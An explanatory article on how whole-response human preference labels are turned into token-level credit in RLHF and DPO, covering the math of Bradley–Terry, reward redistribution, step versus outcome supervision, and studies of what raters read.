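# Which words decide a human preference: whole-response labels and credit for individual tokens

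## How a choice between two responses trains every token

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and usually to imitate example answers. People compare pairs of responses, and an algorithm uses their choices to make responses of the preferred kind more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems trained this way.

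Raters, also called labelers, judge whole responses. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Training can change only these probabilities, so it has to turn a single judgment of a response into many small adjustments to the probabilities of individual tokens, without any indication of which tokens led to the judgment.

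Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and a rater prefers the response "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney." to "The capital of Australia is Sydney, of course." The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response are stored as one preference pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines a preference dataset as a collection of such triples and gives a medical example of what they leave out. When a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat, the label does not show how much the rater valued caution or concision.

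*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, so nine responses yielded 36 comparisons. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They also flagged some faults, such as made-up facts, but each flag applied to the whole output.

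### Scoring the finished response

The older use of the label has two steps: fit a model that scores responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. The first step needs an assumption that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). The function $r$ scores a response, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because only the gap matters. Zhao stresses that the formula is a convenience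 that yields a usable loss, and that using it doesn't require believing that human values are a single number.

A reward model is a network that computes $r$. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a 6-billion-parameter language model, replacing its last layer so that it outputs one number for a prompt and a response. They fitted it by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

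averaged over the comparisons, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The loss is small when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin.

In the second step the language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores each one, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. The score arrives only when the response is complete. To see how it gets back to the tokens, it helps to have the common form in which Wang and colleagues write the update for many training methods, given here up to a scaling factor:

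$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$. The response has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of $y_t$ fastest. The magnitude of the coefficient $c_t$ scales the step for that token, and its sign determines whether the step raises or lowers the token's log-probability.

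In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, $c_t$ is the score of the finished response. The last token gets that score as its reward, and every earlier token gets a reward of zero. The algorithm credits each token with the total reward from its position onward, so every token in a response that scores 2, even a comma, gets a credit of 2.

PPO, the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, varies the coefficients of tokens within a response. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final score from the text so far, and uses its predictions to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better the expected final score becomes with this token than with the policy's average choice at that point. A token that turns a doubtful answer into a good one can then receive a larger coefficient than its neighbours. The training also applies a penalty at each token for drifting from the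 model as it was before reinforcement learning. But the value model learned its predictions from scores of finished responses, since it had no finer human signal to learn from.

GRPO, a later algorithm that uses fewer computing resources, drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. Every token in a response then receives the same advantage. *GMTS* (2026) criticises this approach for ignoring how unequally tokens contribute to the update.

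### Training on the pair directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that solves this problem exactly has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

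$$r(x,y) = \beta\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it is identical for the chosen and the rejected response, and it disappears when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other.

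What remains involves only probabilities that the two models can supply. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Write $a_t$ for the log-ratio of one token, which is the token's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, both given the text before it. The DPO margin $m$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$ for one pair are then

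$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_{t} a_t^{w} - \sum_{t} a_t^{l}\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

with $w$ marking the tokens of the chosen response and $l$ those of the rejected one. (The product $\beta a_t$ goes by the name of implicit token reward; how well it measures a token's credit is a separate question.)

Suppose that partway through training, the log-ratios of the Canberra response sum to 3.0 and those of the Sydney response sum to −1.0. The policy is then about 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce the Canberra response, and a little over a third as likely to produce the Sydney response. The calculation below sets $\beta$ to 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

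| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.1 × (3.0 − (−1.0)) | 0.4 |
| Predicted probability of the rater's choice | σ(0.4) | 0.60 |
| Loss | −ln 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Size of the coefficient on each token | 0.1 × σ(−0.4) | 0.04 |

The last row comes from differentiating the loss. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^{w} \mid x, y_{<t}^{w}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^{l} \mid x, y_{<t}^{l})\Big]$$

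The factor in front doesn't depend on the individual token, so in the Canberra response "Canberra" gets +0.04, and so do "The", the comma and the full stop. Every token in the other response gets −0.04. "Sydney" occurs in both, so the update pushes its probability up where it follows "Canberra, not" and down where it follows "Australia is".

The coefficient depends on the pair as a whole and changes during training. At the start, when the policy and the reference model are identical, the margin is zero and the coefficient is 0.05. If the policy ordered the pair wrongly by the same distance, with a margin of −0.4, the coefficient would be 0.06. It is close to zero for pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. But at any moment each pair has only one coefficient, and many different divisions of the 3.0 among the chosen tokens would produce the same value.

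*GAW-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO therefore assigns the same contribution to tokens that caused a response to be rejected and to tokens in that response that had nothing to do with the rejection. Many tokens seem unlikely to have influenced the choice. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 very frequent token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic.

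### Equal coefficients, unequal changes

DPO does not raise the probability of every chosen token and lower that of every rejected token by the same amount. Saini and colleagues write that "equal coefficients do not imply equal gradients", and the change in a token's probability also depends on all the other gradients.

Tokens in a shared opening cancel out of the update. Both responses about Australia begin "The capital of Australia is". Each of these tokens follows the same text in both responses, so its gradient is the same in both. One copy is multiplied by +0.04 and the other by −0.04, so they cancel exactly. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives this for structured records, where the chosen and rejected outputs often share nearly everything. After the first difference, even matching tokens no longer cancel this way. Both responses have a comma after the city, but one comma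 follows "Canberra" and the other follows "Sydney", so their gradients can differ and the commas take part in the update.

Among the tokens that remain, the size of the gradient depends on how probable the token is. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) gives the derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit as $p(1-p)$. The gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that logit is $1-p$.

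Even in a toy case, how much a chosen token gains depends heavily on its starting probability. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the logits are the only parameters, and training makes one step of size 1 with the coefficient 0.04. A chosen token with probability 0.50 gains about 0.01, one with probability 0.99 gains about 0.000008, and one with probability 0.01 gains about 0.0008. Relative to its starting probability, the rare token gains the most, about 8%, compared with 2% for the token at 0.50. In a response whose wording is mostly predictable, the unexpected tokens produce most of the gradient, whether or not the rater cared about them.

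All tokens in a real model share the same parameters, so updating the model on one token can also change the probabilities of others. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with GRPO. The size of a token's gradient was roughly proportional to $1-p$. Updating only the tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating those high-probability tokens themselves did. In ordinary training, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 that had a positive advantage became more probable after a step, and the rest stayed the same or became less probable.

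That last figure comes from GRPO training on one set of puzzles. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that rare tokens dominate the gradient only while the policy trains on its own fresh samples. As the samples go stale, GRPO's safeguard against large steps removes many rare tokens from the gradient, and common tokens dominate instead. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and has no such safeguard, so neither pattern applies to it directly. The dependence on $1-p$ still applies because it comes from the softmax.

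In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration that a positive coefficient in DPO does not guarantee that a token's probability will rise. They used a single prompt and one-token responses, so there was no doubt about which token deserved the credit. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The margin improved, but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

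In Razin and colleagues' geometric explanation, the update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". The subtraction removes whatever the two words have in common, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. These models had first been trained on the preferred answer, so its probability started high and had more room to drop, but the researchers report similar results for models without that initial training. The effect also occurs beyond toy prompts. When they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

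All this can happen because the loss depends only on the margin. Fodeh and colleagues show that any one chosen token can lose probability while the margin grows, as long as other changes more than make up for it. The probability of "Canberra" could drop, for example, if that of "Sydney" in the rejected response dropped even more. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when Pythia-410M, another small model, was trained on Anthropic's preference data, the whole chosen and rejected responses both lost probability while the gap between them widened.

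### Three ways a word can matter

"This word mattered to the preference" can therefore mean at least three different things, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence.

- The rater looked at it. This is a fact about reading, and a record of where the rater's eyes went would bear on it.
- Changing it would change the choice. This is a fact about the rater's judgement. The test is to alter the word, leave the rest alone and ask again.
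- Training changes its probability. This is a fact about the algorithm and the model, and the way to check it is to compare the token's probability before and after an update.

In the Australian pair, the words a rater notices, the words that decide the choice and the words the update affects can easily differ. A rater might dwell on "of course" because it sounds smug, and still choose the response only because it says "Canberra". The update adjusts the probabilities of "Canberra", "of course" and both commas, each by an amount that depends on how predictable it was. A different rater, who does not know the capital, might choose the same response for its tone, and the stored label would be identical.

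A single word can decide a preference. If "Melbourne" replaced "Canberra" in the chosen response, an informed rater would have no correct answer left to pick. But a response can also win because it is patient or well organised throughout. In that case, replacing any one word would not reverse the choice, although replacing enough of them together would.

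## What a whole-response label leaves undetermined

Suppose raters compared every possible pair of responses to a prompt and never made a mistake. Their choices would determine how much better one whole response is than another, but not how much each token contributed.

To state this exactly, treat a response's score as a sum of token rewards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the Bradley–Terry model in this form, with a reward for each token given the text before it:

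$$R(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$$

Writing a whole-response score as a sum of token scores doesn't restrict what the score can be, because we can always assign the full score to the last token and zero to the others.

### Moving reward along a response

Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each beginning of a response, where a beginning is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The only conditions are that $\Phi$ is zero before the first token and zero again when the response is complete. Now change every token's reward to

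$$r'(x, y_{<t}, y_t) = r(x, y_{<t}, y_t) + \Phi(x, y_{\le t}) - \Phi(x, y_{<t})$$

Each token gains the value of $\Phi$ for the text that includes it and loses the value for the text before it. Whatever one token gains in this way, the next token loses. Over the whole response, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r' = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r + \Phi(\text{complete response}) - \Phi(\text{empty response}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r$$

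Every complete response has the same score under $r$ and $r'$, so every pair has the same score gap, predicted probability and loss. Whole-response labels therefore cannot distinguish $r$ from $r'$, however many are collected.

This $\Phi$ also accounts for every way that two sets of token rewards can differ while giving each complete response the same total. For any two such sets, $\Phi$ at a given beginning is the difference between their sums over the tokens so far. This is well defined because a given text can be reached only by writing its tokens in order. $\Phi$ is zero at the start and at the end, and it turns the first set of rewards into the second. Each unfinished beginning therefore has one free number, and a response of 100 tokens passes through 99 such beginnings.

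Reinforcement-learning researchers call this change of rewards potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires $\Phi$ to be zero at the end and considers the case where it has the same value at every start. Having the same value at every start is enough here too, because only the gap between two scores matters.

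Their paper treats such ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. It is harmless for finding the best policy, because a policy that maximises the total under $r$ also maximises it under $r'$. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to read the token rewards as a record of which words the rater valued, because the labels support every version equally.

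### Two answers about Australia

Return to the question about the capital, with two shorter answers. Both begin "The capital of Australia is". One ends in "Canberra" and scores 1, and the other ends in "Sydney" and scores −1. Treat each word as one token and let the answer stop at the city. All of these divisions fit:

| Division | The five opening words together | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
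| The city takes everything | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The opening earns credit | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| The opening takes blame | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| An absurd division | 100 | −99 | −101 |

Each row gives a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, that a rater will choose the Canberra answer. But the second row penalizes "Sydney" and the third rewards "Canberra", with the other city neutral in each case. The opening's share can also be split among its five words in any way, so "capital" could have 40 and "of" −40.

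The gap between the two cities is 2 in every row only because the cities end the answers, where $\Phi$ must be zero. If a full stop followed each city, that gap could also take any value. For example, the full stop after "Canberra" could carry 1, the full stop after "Sydney" −1, and both cities 0.

By contrast, the advantage is determined once the policy is known. Suppose that after the opening, the policy writes "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. Its expected score at that point is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. The advantage of "Canberra" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the advantage of "Sydney" is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2.

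Every row of the table gives these same two numbers. In the second row, for example, the rewards still to come after the opening are 0 and −2. Their average under the policy is −0.8, and subtracting it gives 0.8 and −1.2 again. In general, changing $r$ to $r'$ lowers both the expected future reward after any particular next token and the policy's average by $\Phi$ of the current text, so the subtraction cancels the change. If the policy always opens with the same five words, each of those words has an advantage of zero.

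The price of this definiteness is that the advantage depends on the policy as well as on the rater. When training has raised "Canberra" to 90%, the expected score is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2 and −1.8. The rater's opinion hasn't changed, but "Canberra" has lost three quarters of its credit. A token's advantage can therefore be very different from how much the rater cared about it. (DPO also selects one division, of the advantage type, as Rafailov and colleagues derive.)

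### What comparisons can reach

A shared opening cancels out of the reward comparison, as it does out of the DPO update, so the label on these two answers is evidence only about what follows "is". Evidence about the opening has to come from answers that begin differently, such as "Canberra is the capital" or a refusal. If two responses differ from the first word, nothing cancels, and the label is evidence about how their total rewards compare.

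With enough pairs that branch at enough points, raters' choices would determine the score of every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Anyone who also knew the policy's probabilities could then compute every advantage by averaging. So the redistribution proof does not by itself show that training can't assign sensible credit. The obstacle is coverage, the extent to which the labelled responses include the ones needed for the calculation. If only two tokens were plausible at each of 100 positions, there would be about 10³⁰ possible responses, and a million pairs would contain almost none of them. Nearly every average therefore rests on responses that no rater has seen, so the credit depends on how the reward model generalises. Researchers can at least choose where responses branch by building minimal pairs.

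Some methods need to score a response before it is finished. Reward-guided text generation leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and steers its output with a reward model that scores each candidate next token together with the text so far. One such method, ARGS, uses a reward model trained only on complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such a reward model may give partial responses arbitrary scores. A partial response's score is the sum of its token rewards, but training constrains only the sums for complete responses, which leaves more unknowns than constraints. In the notation above, redistribution changes a partial response's score by exactly the value of $\Phi$ for that partial response, and the loss does not depend on $\Phi$.

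In the extreme case, a reward model gives every unfinished response a score of zero and assigns the full score at the last token. This model fits the labels perfectly, but using it to steer generation would change nothing until the final token.

The theorem concerns what the loss allows. A real network uses the same parameters for partial and complete responses, so it might score partial ones sensibly without being trained to. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They cut ten pairs to a quarter of their length, ten to half and ten to three quarters, and left ten whole. Two people picked the summary that looked more promising. Leaving out ties, the reward model's choices matched theirs on 80% of the whole pairs but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones. This fits the theorem, but with ten pairs at each length, the difference depends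 on a few judgments. People may also find it hard to say which of two partial summaries is more promising.

### When beginnings inherit the label

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose also training on the beginnings of responses. If a rater preferred one response to another, Rashid and colleagues treat its first ten tokens as preferred to the other's first ten, and do the same at other lengths. No rater compared these beginnings, and many of the labels must be wrong, since a response can open well and end badly.

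They prove that the result still has a definite meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, applying the logistic function to the difference between the scores of two beginnings gives the probability that a response with the first beginning is preferred to one with the second, for responses written the way those in the data were.

To illustrate the last condition with the same example, suppose that 60% of answers in the dataset beginning "The capital of Australia is" end in "Canberra", compared with 90% of those beginning "Australia's capital city is", and that the rest end in "Sydney". With the scores used above, an answer with the first opening beats one with the second about 39% of the time. The reward model learns to score the first opening lower because of how the answers in the dataset happened to continue, even though neither opening contains an error and a rater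 might not care which one the answer uses.

Even these scores don't reproduce the policy that ordinary preference training aims for. Rashid and colleagues note that finding that policy's exact token probabilities would require a sum over all possible continuations. Inheritance can still work in practice, though. On the summarisation task, their method's average reward was 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, as measured by a separate reward model for complete responses. On dialogue the figures were −0.88 and −0.97, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

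### How much information a label carries

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss, and rater error reduces that. Suppose each pair has one correct choice, which is equally likely to be either response, and each rater picks it with probability $p$, independently of other raters. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree 63% of the time, $p$ is about 0.755. (The next section gives measured rates.) The information in one label is then

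$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.20 \text{ bits}$$

The 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT labelers would imply that each was right 84% of the time and that each label carried 0.36 bits. Splitting a ranking of nine responses into 36 comparisons doesn't give 36 times the information of one comparison. Even a perfect ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, because nine responses have 362,880 possible orders.

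Identifying one token in a response of 100 tokens takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. At 0.2 bits per label, that requires at least 34 labels, even if all their information were about the token's location. The labels would have to come from different comparisons, because 34 raters comparing the same two responses would only determine which response is better, which is a single bit.

The estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Raters may disagree because their tastes differ, and then there is no single correct choice and $p$ has no clear meaning. They may also share a habit, such as favouring the longer response, which makes them agree more often than their accuracy warrants. The 6.6-bit figure assumes that exactly one token mattered and that all 100 were equally likely. If only five tokens were serious candidates, 2.3 bits would be enough. If any combination of tokens could have mattered,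 there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and identifying the right one would take 100 bits.

Training also pools evidence across labels. If raters generally dislike "of course", thousands of pairs provide evidence of that, and no single pair has to be enough to establish it. The estimate therefore limits what we can learn about a response from its own label, but not what we can learn about a recurring phrase from a whole dataset.

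### Whether raters add up merits or mistakes

So far the rater has been someone who, in effect, adds up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question that picture. They study tasks in which people compare short segments of behaviour, such as two clips of a vehicle moving across a map. The usual assumption is the partial-return model, in which the choice depends on $G$, the sum of the rewards within each segment:

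$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(G_A - G_B)$$

They propose that people respond instead to regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Where actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment $A$ is

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(\text{start of } A) - \big[G_A + V^*(\text{end of } A)\big]$$

with $V^*$ the total future reward under the best possible play from a given situation. The probability of choosing $A$ is then $\sigma(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))$.

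The two models can favour opposite segments. Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash but scrapes the wall. The partial-return model favours the first clip because the car has lost no reward yet. The regret model favours the second because the first ends with very poor prospects for future reward. In a delivery game on a grid, regret predicted human subjects' choices better than partial return did.

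Knox and colleagues then ask what could be learned from unlimited preferences under each model. They call a model identifiable if every reward function that best fits the preferences has the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial-return model can fail to be in several settings, including tasks where episodes vary in length. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but the best policy is now to wander forever without reaching the goal.

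Another failure arises when choices contain no noise. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10, and a safe option is worth 0. A rater who compares outcomes will rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. These rankings therefore don't show whether the gamble is a good bet, which it is at 11 but not at 9. Preferences between single-step segments also don't reveal how heavily to discount future rewards.

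"Identifiable" here refers to behaviour. Even under the regret model, many step rewards, including the redistributions by $\Phi$, share the same optimal policies.

For complete responses to one prompt, the two models make identical predictions. Both responses start from the same prompt, so the starting values are equal and cancel. Both end in a finished state with no future reward, so the final values are zero. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so chance doesn't affect the regret. The two responses therefore differ in regret only by their difference in total reward. In the Australian example, the best available score is 1, so the Canberra answer has a regret of 0 and the Sydney answer a regret of 2, which gives a gap of 2, as before.

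A rater who adds up merits and a rater who counts departures from the ideal answer would therefore give the same labels. The problem with a constant reward per step is also different for whole responses. They vary in length, so adding a constant to every token's reward changes their relative scores, and the labels can reflect that change.

The same distinction arises when people compare unfinished text or replies in the middle of a conversation. A clarifying question may have little value in itself but still leave the conversation in a better position. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers what happens if raters judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The algorithm then learns an approximation of the advantage under an optimal policy and uses it as if it were reward.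 If the approximation were exact, the optimal policies would be unchanged. In gridworld experiments, errors in the approximation sometimes made the policy seek or avoid the end of an episode for no good reason.

Which model raters follow also depends on what researchers ask of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed subjects in a grid game either the partial return or the regret of each segment, and the subjects' choices moved towards whichever statistic they saw. Teaching people to calculate the statistic had a similar effect, but only the training in partial return carried over to an unfamiliar game. What researchers ask raters of partial text therefore partly determines what the labels measure. Rashid and colleagues asked which beginning looked more promising, a question more about how the text might continue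 than about the merit of the words already there.

### Judging the outcome or judging each step

Labels for smaller pieces of a response ought to settle some of what a single label leaves open. The best-known test of this comes from mathematics, where researchers call a label for the final result "outcome supervision" and a label for each step of the solution "process supervision". A step is usually a line or a sentence, which is much larger than a token.

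In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people judge the steps of solutions written by a model that OpenAI had built from GPT-4. The training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of many attempted solutions to each of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and was right 78.2% of the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, a step-trained reward model choosing among 100 attempts was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on outcomes.

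Those two reward models learned from different solutions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the labels. In a smaller experiment that does isolate it, the researchers gave different kinds of labels to identical sets of solutions, using their large step-trained model in place of the human labelers. Step labels produced better reward models at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. They did better than both labels based on the final answer and outcome labels from the same large model, which could catch a right answer reached by wrong reasoning.

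The benefit of step labels came from locating the first mistake in incorrect solutions. Labeling stopped at the first error, so the step labels for a correct solution contained the same information as an outcome label. In an incorrect ten-step solution, the position of the first mistake added up to 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues attribute the strong results to easier credit assignment.

An earlier comparison by Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that step and outcome supervision reached similar final accuracy on grade-school problems, though step labels needed less data to reach it. Lightman and colleagues explain the differing results by scale. In their curves, a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

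Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a conclusion that seems to point the other way. They prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data have good coverage. Their method fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals and then trains on those rewards as if someone had labelled each step. With $H$ steps and $n$ labelled solutions, the error in a new policy's estimated score is at most of the order of

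$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step in a situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it there.

The result is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards can cancel, as in the redistribution proof, when the rewards are too high early in a solution and too low later. Jia and colleagues' argument relies on situations that many different histories lead to. These histories share the same possible futures, so any difference in their accumulated errors would show up in some of the totals. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same for all histories that lead to a given situation. It then behaves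 like a function $\Phi$ of the situation and cancels over the whole solution.

A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, so two responses that differ in one token never return to the same state. As Jia and colleagues point out in their analysis of DPO, this means that coverage of individual tokens essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to write each token of a 100-token response, it is about 13,800 times as likely to write the whole response. The bound on the amount of data needed grows in proportion to that ratio. When the data are preferences rather than observed scores, the bound also grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

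The theorem and the experiment are therefore compatible. The bound would allow the number of solutions to grow with the cube of the number of steps, a factor of a thousand for ten steps. This growth is polynomial, but most labelling budgets could not cover it. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed gap probably comes from the algorithms, not the labels. Lightman and colleagues' experiment cannot settle this because it compared particular networks at particular dataset sizes.

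Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best. This makes it possible to get step rewards without step labels by sampling many continuations from a given point, scoring the finished results and averaging the scores. The method requires a way to score new responses on demand. A program that checks final answers can do this, but a stored human preference covers only the two responses the rater saw.

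Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses what happens when coverage fails. The setting is a process of $H$ steps in which only the final success or failure is visible. Each step passes on some of the difference between a good and a bad earlier step and blurs the rest. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each step, then telling from outcomes alone whether step $t$ was good requires at least

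$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes, where $\Delta^2$ measures the difference immediately after the step and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, counting both kinds of mistake. (The formula applies when $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1.) With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, judging a step 20 places before the end takes at least 67 outcomes. For a step 100 places before the end, the minimum is about 305,000.

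Inverting the formula gives a critical horizon, the distance from the end beyond which a given number of outcomes is not enough. With a million outcomes, the horizon in Emadi's example is about 110 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 steps for $\eta = 0.7$. Doubling the data at $\eta = 0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps. Emadi says Jia and colleagues' theorem does not extend to this setting because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps. The bound would explain why Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024) found that value models trained on outcomes tend towards nearly constant predictions for the early steps of a solution.

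These numbers apply only partly to human preferences. In Emadi's model, the outcome depends on the final state alone, so an early mistake matters only through its effect on later steps. That suits a calculation in which a checker looks at the last line. But a rater can read the first line of a response directly, and an insult there stays on the page whatever follows. If the state keeps a permanent record of the insult, $\eta$ is 1 and this source of decay disappears. The decay still applies to an early choice of approach, which affects the rater only through the quality of what comes after it.

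## What raters read before they choose

A rater can react directly to the first line of a response only if they read it. To record what people read while comparing responses, researchers have used blurred text that people uncover with a mouse, an eye tracker in a laboratory, and ordinary webcams.

### Uncovering text with a mouse

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built the PreferRead dataset, described in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, by blurring all the text on the screen and having raters uncover it with the mouse. They recorded how long the mouse stayed on each word and dropped stays shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than 4 seconds, which probably reflect passing movements or distraction. Earlier experiments by Wilcox and colleagues (2024) had found such mouse traces about as sensitive as eye tracking to the effects psychologists look for in reading. The method is less natural,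 though, and some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

Three hundred people recruited online each judged ten of 1,000 pairs of responses from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, so every pair had three raters. Prompts averaged 84 words, chosen responses 142 and rejected responses 130.

In 54% of trials, raters left the prompt or a response and later came back to it. They returned to the response they went on to choose in 38.4% of trials, to the prompt in 26.1% and to the response they rejected in 25.4%. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74.0% went back to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest this was a final check before submitting. If so, much of the re-reading came after the decision and can't have caused it.

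Many raters chose without finishing. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, roughly 17% and 11% of the average lengths. They rarely skipped words near the beginning, and skipped more and more towards the end, especially in rejected responses. De Langis and colleagues conjecture that raters often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. (Reward models trained on truncated responses provide a separate test of how much the endings matter.)

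Coverage, the share of words on which the mouse rested for at least 160 milliseconds, averaged 55% for responses and 59% for prompts. The remainder includes words such as "a" and "the", which readers barely pause on. The count of skipped words must use a stricter definition, since the uncovered 45% of a 130-word response would be about 59 words.

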